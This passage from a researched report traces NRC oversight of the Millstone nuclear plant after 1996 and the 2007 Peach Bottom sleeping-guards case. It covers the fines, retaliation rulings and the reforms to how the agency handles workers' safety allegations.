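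The NRC had stronger powers than it used. It could order a plant to shut down, but had done this to an operating plant only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. It could also fine a company up to $110,000 a day for each violation. In the 1996 fiscal year it fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million, an average of about $132,000 each. The NRC estimated that a shutdown cost a company between $249,000 and $310,000 a day, so the average fined plant paid less that year than it would have lost in one day out of service.

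The NRC was also slow to use its watch list. It had known that about half the plants on the list were poor performers long before it added them. It listed Salem only after the owner had shut the plant down, and it never listed Cooper. The auditors found that the NRC had no process for ensuring that a company's managers were competent, although its officials agreed that good management was important to safety.

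GAO did not judge whether any of the plants was unsafe, and it acknowledged that the industry's safety record was improving overall. It expected Jackson's reforms to help, but warned that changing the NRC's "culture of tolerating problems" would not be easy. GAO's *NRC Challenges* (1999) still described the agency's oversight as "inadequate and slow".

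## Restart, penalties and the ruling on the original claim, 1997 to 1999

The NRC could inspect Millstone's pumps and valves before it let the reactors restart, but it also had to decide whether people there were still afraid to report problems. Its own staff had missed that fear in interviews in 1990, so its order of 24 October 1996 gave much of the job to an outside overseer. Before restarting any unit, Northeast had to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them, and hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan. The overseer would stay until the company had shown the NRC, through its performance, that it had corrected the original problems.

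### Measuring whether workers felt free to speak

Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants, which the NRC approved in 1997. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, told the commissioners that NRC staff had interviewed each member of Little Harbor's team by telephone and asked both companies to certify under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent of Northeast. One member was a lawyer who specialised in wrongful dismissal, and others had dealt with similar problems at nuclear plants in Texas. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*, adds that the contract barred Little Harbor from other work for Northeast for 12 months after the oversight ended. This removed a reason to write favourable reports in the hope of future business.

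Northeast expanded its internal concerns programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25. It also created a panel of employees to monitor the programme and, later, a board of managers to check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation. The company set itself four conditions for restart:

- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- managers evaluated, prioritised and resolved those concerns effectively;
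- the internal concerns programme could deal with issues that employees had not been able to resolve elsewhere;
- line managers could find and fix parts of the organisation where people did not feel free to speak.

Little Harbor drew up 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and matched them to these conditions. It graded each from red, for a significant weakness, to green, for world-class performance, with three shades of yellow between them. Red and the lowest shade of yellow were not good enough for restart.

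Little Harbor based its grades mainly on structured interviews. It interviewed 239 people in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group and department, and asked whether they would raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle them properly. A frightened employee might still have given a safe answer, as the NRC's earlier reviewers had warned. But Little Harbor could compare the two rounds, and it also read case files, observed meetings and investigated complaints of retaliation.

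Most measures improved. In Northeast's own surveys, employees rated their managers on a scale from 1 to 8, and the average rose from 4.7 in November 1996 to 5.8 a year later. By April 1998, 88 per cent of the people Little Harbor contacted said they would use the concerns programme again.

Some of the other figures were harder to interpret. Northeast had identified 33 trouble spots in mid-1997 and had only nine left by March 1998, but it had stopped listing new ones that it caught early. NRC staff warned that the number might no longer be useful. Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations, and by April it was fully satisfied with Northeast's response to only 43. It wanted to keep monitoring another 24 and had yet to finish evaluating 40.

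The NRC received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, up from 71 the year before and more than for any other nuclear plant. Callan's staff did not think this showed a failing workplace, because the number of concerns employees raised inside the company had risen from 96 to 199. For every allegation to the NRC, Northeast had received 1.4 concerns in 1996 and 2.7 in 1997. Thompson's staff had recommended this comparison, and the increase suggested that employees trusted the company more.

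The strongest evidence against the recovery was two dismissals in the summer of 1997, when Little Harbor was already on site. Two contract workers had questioned the manual for testing and maintaining motor-operated valves. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Proposes $88,000 Fine Against Northeast Nuclear for Discriminatory Action* (1999), their supervisor recommended dismissing them and the department's manager agreed. Neither the officer overseeing the recovery nor the contracts and legal departments objected. Northeast reversed the dismissals after it and Little Harbor investigated.

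NRC officials drew different lessons from this episode. Callan's staff praised Northeast for admitting its mistake and acting promptly, and noted that the company had created the disciplinary board in response. The NRC's regional administrator later wrote that senior managers had been slow to recognise the signs of retaliation. He also criticised the company for not training contractors' supervisors in the rule against retaliation, even though the 1996 order had called for a workplace where people could speak freely.

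### Restart and closure

On 15 June 1998 the commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July, after more than two years out of service. They kept Little Harbor in place. NRC staff then visited about every three weeks and carried out two evaluations, each lasting a week.

In January 1999 Travers recommended lifting the order. He reported that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over four or five months, but conceded that there was "still some fragility" in the programmes and that management was being reorganised. Little Harbor's president told the commissioners that the firm was no longer needed full time. Three members of an employees' group were generally positive, but Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council and a local group, Friends of a Safe Millstone, wanted Little Harbor to remain on call.

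The commissioners approved ending the order on 9 March 1999. The same day, NRC staff proposed an $88,000 fine for the 1997 dismissals. The commissioners already knew about the case when they made their decision, because Travers had told them in January that the penalty would probably come after it.

Unit 2 had also restarted by late May 1999, after about three years shut down. Unit 1 never restarted. Northeast told the NRC on 21 July 1998 that it would close the unit permanently, and the NRC dropped the requirement for an independent check of the reactor's design.

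The shutdown cost far more than any fine. The NRC's industry-wide estimate was $249,000 to $310,000 for each day out of service. At that rate, closing Unit 3 alone for about 820 days would have cost roughly $205 million to $255 million, though this is only an illustration because the daily rate is not specific to Millstone.

### The fines and the criminal case

On 10 December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million for violations that its inspectors had found at the three reactors between October 1995 and the end of 1996. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Detroit Edison* describes it as the largest civil penalty the agency had ever proposed. Northeast agreed to pay and said it would not pass the cost on to customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *EA-96-034* (1997), the notice that accompanied the fine, divides it into four parts:

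| Reason | Amount |
|---|---|
| Failing to correct known problems | $1,000,000 |
| Inadequate engineering and design records | $500,000 |
| Breaking the operating limits attached to the licences | $500,000 |
| Failures in quality assurance | $100,000 |

The fine was about as much as a week of lost operation at one reactor cost. The NRC wrote that it might have set a larger fine if Northeast had not already kept all three units shut for so long.

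Federal prosecutors then brought a separate case. On 27 September 1999 two subsidiaries, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company and Northeast Utilities Service Company, pleaded guilty to a total of 25 felony counts and agreed to pay $5 million each. Blaha (1999) told the commissioners in the *Weekly Information Report* that Northeast Nuclear's $5 million was the largest penalty, civil or criminal, in the history of the commercial nuclear industry.

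Between 1992 and 1996 the company falsely certified to the NRC that trainee reactor operators had completed the training required before their licence examinations. The deception was discovered when six of seven candidates for Unit 1 failed the examination in December 1996. The other offences concerned pollution at Millstone and Devon, a fossil-fuel power station. Employees had diluted waste water samples before testing them, and the company had discharged hydrazine, a highly toxic chemical, without permission.

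Across both companies, the $10 million consisted of $6.7 million in fines and $3.3 million in donations. The plea agreement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Northeast Utilities Service Company* (1999) covers six counts under the Clean Water Act and sets a fine of $3.35 million, plus $1.65 million in donations for public land and an environmental engineering clinic. The service company also had to accept three years' probation and annual environmental audits. None of the charges concerned the fuel pool. "We failed to live up to what was required of us," Northeast's chief executive, Michael Morris, said in the Associated Press' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

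### Three retaliation cases

The 1996 order addressed the workplace as a whole. Individual employees were still waiting for the NRC to decide whether Northeast had punished them, and three cases at the Office of Investigations tested how the agency made such decisions.

One of them concerned redundancies in January 1996, when Northeast dismissed 102 of about 3,200 employees. Three of those dismissed said the company had chosen them because they had raised safety concerns. NRC staff decided in December 1997 to take enforcement action, but reversed that decision in 1998. The Inspector General criticised the staff's handling of the case in a report dated 31 December 1998. Jackson, the NRC's chairman, sent the report to the staff for corrective action, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Chairman Jackson Directs Staff Review, Appropriate Corrective Actions* (1999). On 28 January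 1999 she also appointed a team under Paul Bollwerk, an administrative judge, to re-examine this case and two others.

In March, the team's *Report of Review* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999) explained part of the confusion over the redundancies. The investigator and his field office director had disagreed about the strength of the evidence. The Office of Investigations had a procedure for resolving such disputes, but nobody used it because the case report contained no written conclusion. After leaks from the NRC, federal prosecutors had asked the office to leave conclusions out of its Millstone reports. NRC lawyers had also limited their advice to whether they had a "legal objection" to enforcement, so they could approve a case they expected to lose.

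The team found too little evidence that the redundancies were retaliation. Colleagues of all three men confirmed weaknesses in their work that justified their low scores. The team could not compare those scores with other people's, because Northeast had destroyed the records of everyone it kept. Alan Rosenthal, a former NRC appeals judge who advised the team, doubted that the missing records would have helped. About 90 employees had raised concerns through the company's internal programme since 1990, and five of them lost their jobs, or about one in 18, compared with one in 31 across the workforce. At the workforce rate, about three of the 90 would have lost their jobs, so the difference could easily be chance.

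The team did find discrimination in the other two cases. One involved the two engineering supervisors whom Northeast demoted in November 1993, including the one who had supported a colleague's concerns about the fuel pool. Senior managers chose the new supervisors at a meeting without looking at performance appraisals, and considered only people whom someone present had proposed. Nobody proposed these two, despite their strong records. The company could not give a credible reason for replacing one of them with someone who had only been an acting supervisor.

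The remaining case concerned an electrical engineering supervisor whom Northeast dismissed in August 1995. He had reported that his manager threatened to fire him and a colleague if work on a safety system delayed the end of a refuelling. The company blamed him for an error that occurred while he was on holiday, then gave supervisory duties to the engineer mainly responsible for it. An internal grievance committee reinstated him because Northeast had not given him a chance to improve. In August 1998, NRC staff told Northeast that they lacked the evidence to find discrimination.

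### How much proof the NRC should need

Managers rarely admit to retaliation, so these cases depended on circumstantial evidence. The hardest part was showing that the employer took adverse action because of the worker's protected activity.

The team considered four standards of proof. The lowest was a *prima facie* case, which might need little more than an adverse action soon after the worker raised a concern. The Department of Labor used this standard to decide whether to investigate, because a worker has little access to the employer's files. The team thought it too weak for the NRC, whose investigators could obtain documents and question witnesses. It also rejected "clear and convincing evidence" and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", because either would have required the agency to have more evidence to bring a charge than to prove it at a hearing.

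A hearing would apply the remaining standard, a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a violation is more likely than not. The team therefore proposed that the NRC ask whether it could reasonably expect to meet that standard with the available evidence. The same test would apply to companies and individual managers, although the NRC could still treat them differently when deciding on a penalty.

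The team also had to define how much a worker's concern must influence an employer's decision for it to count as retaliation. It rejected a requirement that the employer would not have acted "but for" the concern, since an employer can have several motives. It also thought a trivial influence should not be enough. The concern had to be a meaningful ingredient in the decision, and showing only that a manager knew about it would not prove that. A company's history of retaliation could support an inference, or decide between two equally plausible ones, but could not prove a case by itself.

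This standard still left room for disagreement. Rosenthal wrote that he had completely reversed his first impression of one case after more thought, even though the team had six weeks to study files that NRC staff would normally have to assess much faster. He praised the investigators' work and thought that in some cases the opposite conclusion would also have been reasonable. The team wanted investigators, lawyers and enforcement staff to write down their reasoning early, so that any later change of mind could be explained.

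### Enforcement against the team's advice

The team had found discrimination, but it advised the NRC to take no enforcement action. It reasoned that the 1996 order had already forced Northeast to correct the conditions behind the violations, so a further sanction would punish the company without improving anything. The team also calculated that each case could justify a fine of $176,000 if the commissioners decided to impose one.

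On 6 April 1999, the commissioners cited Northeast for three violations, one for each employee, at the second-highest severity level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *EA-98-325* (1999), the notice to the company, explains that they waived a "substantial" fine because of the improvements at Millstone, but wanted to make clear that managers must not repeat the conduct.

The NRC also acted against individuals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Announces Enforcement Actions for Discrimination at Millstone Based on Independent Review* (1999) reports that a former vice president received a notice of violation and four other managers received letters of reprimand. Its *NRC Completes Agency Action on Letters of Reprimand Issued to Millstone Managers* (2000) records that the agency later withdrew one letter after the manager supplied new evidence that he was not responsible. These decisions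 came between three and a half and more than five years after the retaliation against the employees.

### The ruling on Galatis's petition

The NRC answered the August 1995 petition in two parts. In December 1996 it partly granted the requests to suspend and revoke Unit 1's licence and to study a complete loss of water from the fuel pool. It concluded that Units 1 and 3 and Seabrook could safely move full cores, and that Unit 2 did not routinely move its full core.

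"Partly granted" was a generous description, because the NRC never suspended or revoked the licence. Its final decision, *Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1999), linked this outcome to the reactor's permanent closure. But Northeast itself chose to close the reactor, and announced the closure 19 months after the 1996 decision.

In its final decision on the request for enforcement action, dated 27 July 1999, the NRC ruled that routine full-core offloads had not broken the licence. The safety report called them "abnormal" or "emergency" operations, but the agency did not read those words as a promise to perform them rarely. Northeast had told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting on 16 June 1988, and the staff had accepted that the plant could cool a full core. The NRC also encouraged full-core offloads at many plants as a way to reduce risk during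 shutdowns.

How the crews carried out the offloads was another matter. The NRC had cited Northeast in May for four violations:

- Crews moved fuel before the assumed delay times, and nobody had evaluated whether this was acceptable. This applied to one partial offload as well as the full-core ones.
- They connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool without an approved procedure.
- In its licence application of 24 June 1988, Northeast described delay times that did not match its actual practice.
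- In its event report of October 1993, it left out the early starts.

Northeast told the NRC about its full-core offloads at a meeting eight days before the 1988 application. NRC staff therefore had reason to know how much fuel the crews moved, but the application was misleading about when the crews moved it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the company had acted in careless disregard of the rules, which it counted as wilful. It based this finding on managers' long failure to set standards and correct problems, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive it. Its notice to Northeast, *EA-96-151* (1999), left open whether those who prepared the applications had missed the discrepancy or had noticed it and kept quiet.

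The NRC did not fine Northeast again. The five-year limit on fines had passed for three of the violations. Northeast had waived the limit for the event report on 15 October 1998, three days before it would have expired. The NRC said it would not have fined the company in any case, because Northeast had paid the $2.1 million penalty, replaced almost all its managers and kept the reactors shut while it fixed the underlying problems. Investigators had finished in March 1996, more than three years before the notice.

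### Was Galatis right?

The ruling supports some of his claims and rejects others.

| Claim | NRC's finding |
|---|---|
| Routine full-core offloads broke Unit 1's licence | Rejected |
| Crews moved fuel too early | Upheld |
| Northeast relied on cooling arrangements it had not properly analysed | Upheld |
| Northeast obtained two licence amendments with false statements | Partly upheld: incomplete and inaccurate information in one application |
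| Northeast broke the rules knowingly | Careless disregard, not proven intent |
| Units 2 and 3 and Seabrook also broke their licences with full-core offloads | Not upheld |
| The practice exposed the public to unacceptable risk | Not upheld |

The NRC therefore vindicated Galatis only in part. On the NRC's reading, he was mistaken about the practice that made the case famous. But he was right that Northeast's analysis did not cover what its crews were doing, the gap he had noticed in 1992.

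The NRC described the danger slightly differently in its press release and its notice. The press release, *NRC Staff Cites Northeast Nuclear Energy Company for Spent Fuel Pool Violations* (1999), describes the violations as having no safety significance because crews always preserved the safety margins. In the notice, the agency wrote only that there had been no actual safety consequences. It added that the pool could have exceeded its temperature limit, and that running the connected cooling systems without procedures had made them potentially less reliable.

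### Paperwork or risk?

These findings lend some support to the wider criticism that the NRC punished Millstone more for poor paperwork than for endangering the public. The agency acknowledged that the violations behind the $2.1 million fine had not harmed public health or safety. Northeast's risk analysts also estimated that postponing repairs and other tasks until after Unit 3's restart had no measurable effect on the chance of damage to the reactor core. On this view, the NRC kept reactors closed for years while engineers corrected records, instead of concentrating on the few faults that mattered to safety.

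But the largest part of the fine was for leaving known problems uncorrected, and several of the violations involved equipment that did not work. In one engineering violation, Northeast left small holes out of the fuel pool's return pipes when it altered the pool in 1978 and 1988. The holes would have stopped water from siphoning out through a broken pipe, and drainage is a more serious accident than boiling. Northeast did not notice the omission until August 1995, the month of Galatis's petition.

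Records also matter because analysts use them to estimate risk. For the 1994 refuelling, Holtec calculated safe waiting times assuming that cooling water would flow at 1,250 gallons a minute, but Northeast's procedure did not require operators to maintain that flow. Even a correct calculation might therefore not have described the operation the crew carried out.

Public Citizen, a campaign group, thought the NRC was too lenient about such differences. Its *Regulations Violated at Nuclear Reactors Across Country* reports that 102 of 111 reactors operated outside their design basis at some point between October 1996 and May 1999. The group attacked what it called an "amnesty", under which the NRC would penalise only the worst violations until March 2001. The same figure could also support leniency, because a standard that nearly every plant fails does little to identify the dangerous ones.

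The NRC moved towards judging violations by risk. In April 2000 it replaced the watch list with the Reactor Oversight Process, which is still the basis of its inspections. Inspectors give each finding a colour according to its significance. For faults that affect the reactor, green means the finding adds less than one in a million a year to the chance of core damage, and red means more than one in 10,000, with white and yellow in between. Plants also report performance indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, on a similar colour scale. A published table sets out how the NRC will respond to each combination of results, from routine inspection to keeping the plant shut. Under the watch list, senior managers had relied much more on their own judgement.

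*Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists* urged a Senate subcommittee to judge the NRC's new processes by their results rather than the agency's plans. A scale based on core damage fit Galatis's concern poorly, because the fuel had already left the core. His claims about inaccurate reports would still have mattered, since the NRC kept its older system of severity levels and fines for wilful violations, retaliation and false information.

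The new system had no performance indicator for whether workers felt free to speak. The NRC treated that freedom as one of several influences on every part of a plant's operation, and expected any serious weakness in it to show up in the indicators and inspection findings.

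## Reforms to intake and their failure at Peach Bottom, 1996 to 2010

The NRC had no performance indicator for workers' fear of speaking up, so it relied heavily on its allegation programme to detect that fear. The agency had been rebuilding the programme since the spring of 1996. On 14 May that year, six weeks after the last of Millstone's reactors shut down, it published a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2008, the agency expects employers to encourage people to raise concerns with them or with the NRC, and to review the concerns promptly, give them the right priority, resolve them and report back.

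The statement responded to the charge by Lieberman's team that the NRC had done too little to create these conditions, but it was guidance rather than a regulation. The commissioners also worried about the staff's workload. Callan (1997) reports in *Re-evaluation of SECY-96-199 Issues* that, when considering the draft statement in April 1996, they asked for a plan to concentrate resources on the most serious discrimination cases.

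### What changed after Millstone

The NRC had created the post of Agency Allegation Advisor in 1994, which gave the programme a full-time head. Over time, the advisor's duties came to include assessing each regional office every two years, meeting the allegation coordinators at least once a year and reporting on trends. These duties addressed several faults that Lieberman's team had found.

The 1999 version of the NRC's directive on allegations also required a review board to meet within 30 days of the agency receiving an allegation, or as soon as possible if there might be an immediate danger. That allowed more time than in 1990, but by 2008 the NRC also aimed to close 80 per cent of technical allegations within 150 days, 90 per cent within 180 and all within 360.

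Discrimination cases were harder to speed up. In November 2000 an NRC task group discussed them at a public meeting in Waterford, near Millstone, where an NRC official said they took about 180 days on average. Paul Blanch, whom Northeast had brought back as a consultant to its concerns programme, replied that the slower cases were the ones likely to end up in the press. Ellen Ginsberg of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, thought the cases should take days. According to the NRC's *Summary of November 1, 2000 Discrimination Task Group Meeting, Waterford, CT*, a Millstone engineer who had won his own complaint said that none of the 22 people he knew who had filed one was happy with how the agencies had handled it.

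The Millstone review group had criticised the NRC's terse replies to allegers. Under the 1999 directive, staff would typically first contact the alleger to check that they had understood the concern. After a staff paper in 2002, the commissioners also told staff how to respond to allegers who wrote back after a case had closed.

The NRC's annual reports on allegation trends carried out another of the 1994 recommendations. Staff used the figures to decide where to look more closely. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, describes an early case at Zion in Illinois. In 1997, the NRC had received 27 allegations from workers there by July, 15 of them about harassment or discrimination, and it called the owner to a meeting. In January 2009, it warned the owner of Susquehanna about a possible chilled work environment after allegations there rose sharply.

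In October 2004 the NRC began offering mediation to workers who alleged retaliation, before it opened an investigation. It hoped that a quick settlement would do less damage to a workplace than a long inquiry. In 2008 it made 45 offers, of which 19 led to mediation and 11 to a settlement. If a case settled, the NRC would not investigate the alleged retaliation or penalise the company for it. A worker could get a remedy in weeks or months instead of years, but the NRC never established whether a manager had broken the law. Campaigners later complained that some workers had chosen mediation without understanding this.

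### The letter about sleeping guards

Peach Bottom is a two-reactor plant in York County, Pennsylvania. In 2007 Exelon held the license, and a contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards. One of them, Kerry Beal, noticed colleagues sleeping in the watchtowers and in the ready room, where off-patrol guards could eat or read but had to be able to respond to an attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *No more “alarming” safety issues at Peach Bottom, feds report*, Beal told his superiors, then had a former supervisor write to the NRC.

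The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what happened to the letter. A former security manager for Wackenhut wrote it and gave it to the NRC's resident inspectors, and Region I received it on 27 March. He wrote that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer, and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He added that Exelon had surveyed the guards before, but they had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. He suggested putting cameras in the towers and the "staging areas" (the ready room). He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut that the letter existed.

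A regional engineer checked the plant's history and found three allegations from 2005, about fatigue, retaliation and guards sleeping in the towers, none of which the NRC had substantiated. The engineer also thought the manager's letter contradicted itself. The manager had written that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers, but also that the sleepers were out of sight, and nobody asked the manager to explain.

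The earlier results were weak evidence against the claim, because guards who covered for each other could deceive interviewers and inspectors. To use invented numbers, if an inquiry would catch sleeping guards only one time in ten, someone who first thought the claim as likely true as false should still put it at 42 per cent after three inquiries had found nothing. The engineer told the Inspector General that he had wondered how many times the NRC should review the same unsubstantiated allegations.

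Region I's review board met on 29 March and 11 April. It decided that there was no immediate safety issue and that Exelon should investigate. The Office of Investigations declined to open a case because the letter contained no names or dates.

The region wrote to Exelon on 30 April. It asked about guards sleeping in the towers "and other areas", about fear of retaliation, and about whether Exelon's managers knew of the problem and failed to act. It did not mention the staging areas or the guards who woke each other for radio checks.

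That same day, four NRC security inspectors began a routine week-long inspection at Peach Bottom. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) records that they toured three of the towers. At least two of them knew about the allegation, one from attending the first board meeting, but nobody had asked them to look for sleeping guards.

### Exelon's inquiry

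Exelon assigned two investigators from its corporate staff who did not report to the plant's managers. They interviewed five Exelon managers and nine guards, and reviewed work-hour records and reports to the company's concerns programmes. They concentrated on the towers, the only place the NRC had named, and never visited the ready room. They interviewed no Wackenhut managers and nobody from the shift that Beal was filming, which was off duty at the time.

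On 30 May Exelon reported that it had not substantiated any of the three concerns. It listed its safeguards, including random radio checks, supervisor visits to each post at least twice a shift, and a rule that guards stand up and walk around about every 15 minutes.

The NRC inspector who reviewed this answer doubted that supervisors' visits would catch many sleepers, because a guard in a tower would have warning. He thought random radio checks were the only practical way to catch them. But the manager had explained in his letter how guards got around radio checks. The inspector telephoned the plant on 11 June, learned that the checks covered every guard on duty, and was satisfied. Region I closed the allegation as unsubstantiated on 22 August, after 148 days, within its 150-day target.

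### The video

On 10 September a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told Region I that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, but refused to give details. The review board met the same day, judged the matter potentially significant and alerted Exelon. The Inspector General found this inconsistent with the region's response in March, when it had received a fuller description of similar behaviour. The main difference between the two reports was that the reporter had a recording.

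Exelon started its own interviews, and several guards identified the colleague they believed had made the video. He refused to answer Exelon's questions without the NRC present, and NRC staff interviewed him on 18 September. The NRC's review team said staff saw the recording on 19 September, while the Inspector General said they saw it on 20 September. The footage was soon on national television. The Washington Examiner reports that Beal turned to filming because the response to his complaint disappointed him, but the NRC dated the first recording to March, the same month as the letter.

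From 21 to 28 September, the NRC carried out an augmented inspection, a special investigation it reserves for more serious events. The inspectors confirmed that the video showed ten guards from one shift on four occasions between March and August. Supervisors could not make surprise visits to the ready room because guards kept it locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. The inspectors concluded that the sleeping had weakened parts of the plant's defences but had not significantly degraded its overall security. Guards from that shift denied knowing of any inattentive colleagues, even though the NRC had the recording.

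In late September, Exelon decided to end Wackenhut's contract at Peach Bottom, and it later replaced the firm's guards at all ten of its nuclear plants. The NRC said in a public statement that the plant's security had been adequate throughout, but conceded that parts of its own oversight "did not work the way we expected".

On 6 January 2009 the NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000 after its investigators found that several guards had been deliberately inattentive and that others had deliberately failed to report them. Exelon agreed to pay, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRC proposes $65K fine over napping nuke plant guards* (2009). World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations* adds that the NRC gave the company credit for prompt and thorough corrective action. Nine months earlier the NRC had proposed twice as much, $130,000, over sleeping Wackenhut guards at Turkey Point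 in Florida.

Peter Stockton, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, thought the $65,000 fine was no deterrent to Exelon, which had made $2.7 billion in 2008, or $65,000 about every 13 minutes. In *Peter Stockton's comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference seminar*, he calculated that the NRC could have charged up to $23 million by applying the maximum daily fine from March to September. That assumes the NRC could have proved a violation on every one of those days, but the video covered four occasions. Four days at the maximum rate would have cost Exelon $520,000.

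### Two verdicts on the NRC

The NRC's review team reported in February 2008. The two reviewers had not been involved in the case, but Region I's deputy administrator oversaw them, so the region was supervising a review of itself. The team found that the region had followed the allegation process for two of the three concerns. On the third, about Exelon's managers, it thought staff should have examined the company's answer more thoroughly, but it was not convinced that a better inquiry would have reached a different conclusion.

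The Inspector General, who investigated after the Project on Government Oversight complained in September 2007, was more critical and found that Region I had barely tested Exelon's answer. Its staff had not asked how the company chose the people it interviewed, or how it could observe guards at random in towers that nobody could approach unnoticed. They could also have contacted the manager, given Exelon more detail, and asked the inspectors already going to the plant to look into the matter.

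The manager told the Inspector General that he would have helped if the NRC had contacted him, and that he could have named guards who would confirm that others were sleeping. His account weakens the review team's doubt that more effort would have mattered. The guards who later denied everything to the NRC came from the shift on the video and were not necessarily the ones he would have named.

The two reviews also disagreed about whether the region should have referred the concerns to Exelon. In the 1999 directive, the NRC encouraged staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees, but excluded allegations against a licensee's management. Two of the three concerns were about Exelon's management, and the Inspector General concluded that the region had violated that exclusion.

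Lisamarie Jarriel, the Agency Allegation Advisor, had assessed the case for Region I and thought the referral was proper. She reasoned that the region had written to senior executives far removed from the guards and had taken out any suggestion of deliberate wrongdoing. She also argued that the allegation raised an overriding safety issue, which would have justified telling Exelon whatever the other circumstances. But the review board had twice decided that there was no immediate safety issue, and the region waited more than a month before writing to Exelon, so the Inspector General's reading fits the directive better.

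### Should the accused company investigate?

Allegers had told Lieberman's team that they objected to the NRC referring allegations to licensees, and the Peach Bottom case revived that objection. By 2008 the agency was asking licensees to evaluate about 40 per cent of the allegations it received.

The NRC defended the practice by arguing that the licensee has the first duty to keep its plant safe, and that its staff can reach the equipment, records and people involved at once. If someone reports that a pump may fail tonight, the company can send an engineer to look at it. A company's answer also gives the NRC some idea of how well the company handles its workers' concerns. Cost mattered too. Region I held about 350 review board meetings in 2007, and the inspector who accepted Exelon's answer said the NRC could not afford routine inspections to verify what licensees told it.

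These arguments are strongest when the evidence is a pump or a document. At Peach Bottom the evidence was what guards were willing to say about each other, and Exelon's access to the site was little help if the guards were afraid to tell Exelon the truth. The process was also slow, since Exelon did not hear of the problem until 34 days after Region I did.

The Project on Government Oversight, or POGO, wanted to reverse the policy. In 2009 it wrote to Jarriel that the directive should call for staff to send "as few allegations as possible" to licensees. It gave five reasons:

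- People go to the NRC because they want the NRC to act, often after trying the company or because they fear it.
- A company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own managers.
- The NRC can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, which a licensee cannot.
- Many guards believed the NRC was in the licensees' pocket, and independent investigations would help to change their minds.
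- The NRC could largely avoid exposing allegers if it did most of the work itself.

POGO accepted that the company must know about an immediate danger, and that its proposal would require more NRC staff.

The risk of exposing an alleger also makes a company's inquiry less effective. To protect the manager and his sources, NRC staff apparently withheld details that would have helped Exelon find the sleeping guards. One of Exelon's investigators said that the company might have approached the case differently if it had known more, and that it had asked the NRC for fuller information in the past. When the NRC investigates an allegation itself, its inspectors can use everything the alleger has told them. They may still reveal the source by going straight to the right room, but they do not have to describe the complaint to the company first.

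### The policy the NRC adopted

A panel of senior NRC executives, chaired by Bruce Mallett, considered the review team's recommendations in the NRC's *Report of the Senior Executive Review Panel* (2008). The NRC issued interim guidance in December 2008 and presented it at a public discussion on 13 February 2009. The slides (NRC, 2009) described the policy of asking licensees for information as "affirmed". The guidance changed when and how staff should ask. POGO called the changes a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

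The NRC had encouraged staff to refer as many allegations as possible. A new directive, issued on 15 November 2010, instead told them to request information from the licensee "whenever possible and appropriate". The table compares the failures at Peach Bottom with the new instructions. The first instruction comes from the 2008 interim guidance and the others from the 2010 directive.

| What happened in 2007 | New instruction to NRC staff |
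|---|---|
| Nobody contacted the manager, because he had asked them not to | Contact every alleger who leaves contact details, even one who asks for no further contact |
| The NRC's letter left out the staging areas and the radio checks | Give the licensee enough detail to evaluate the concern without identifying the alleger, and ask it to call the NRC to agree on the scope |
| Exelon interviewed 14 people, none from the shift on the video | Ask the licensee to justify how many people it interviewed and what it asked them |
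| Region I checked Exelon's answer with one telephone call | Verify some of the licensee's information by another means |
| Nobody asked the visiting security inspectors to look for sleeping guards | Tell inspectors about open allegations in the areas they will inspect |

Review boards also had to record why they were asking the licensee about an allegation, and to consider the alleger's views and the company's record of answering such requests. These changes would have made it harder to accept an inquiry as thin as Exelon's.

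The NRC relaxed one rule, though. The 1999 directive had excluded allegations against a licensee's management from referral to the licensee. The 2010 version excluded only those against senior management, or against the people who would normally receive the request, where this made an independent and effective evaluation unlikely. This exception is close to Jarriel's reasoning, and a board could probably have used it to send the Peach Bottom concerns to Exelon's head office again. The 2010 directive also accepted follow-up questions to the licensee as a way to verify its answer, and Region I's inspector had already asked some when he telephoned the plant in June 2007.

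## How an allegation is handled today

The NRC revised its allegation directive in 2016 and again in January 2024, but kept most of the rules it had written after Peach Bottom. An invented case shows how the current version works. An instrument technician at a two-reactor plant calls an NRC resident inspector with three concerns. She says that technicians used an out-of-date procedure to set one of the four sensors that start the emergency cooling system, and that the company closed her internal report about it without checking. She says a supervisor signed records of sensor tests that nobody carried out. She also says the supervisor took away her role as team leader after she complained.

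### From the phone call to the review board

Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, so the NRC trains all new staff in the process, normally within 30 days of their starting work. People make allegations in person or by telephone, email or letter, and staff can also find them in news reports and on social media. The inspector asks the technician for as much detail as she can give, and for her name and telephone number in case the agency has questions later. He explains how far the NRC can protect her identity, and he cannot accept anything off the record. If she refused to give her name, he would note the number on his telephone's display and tell her he had done so.

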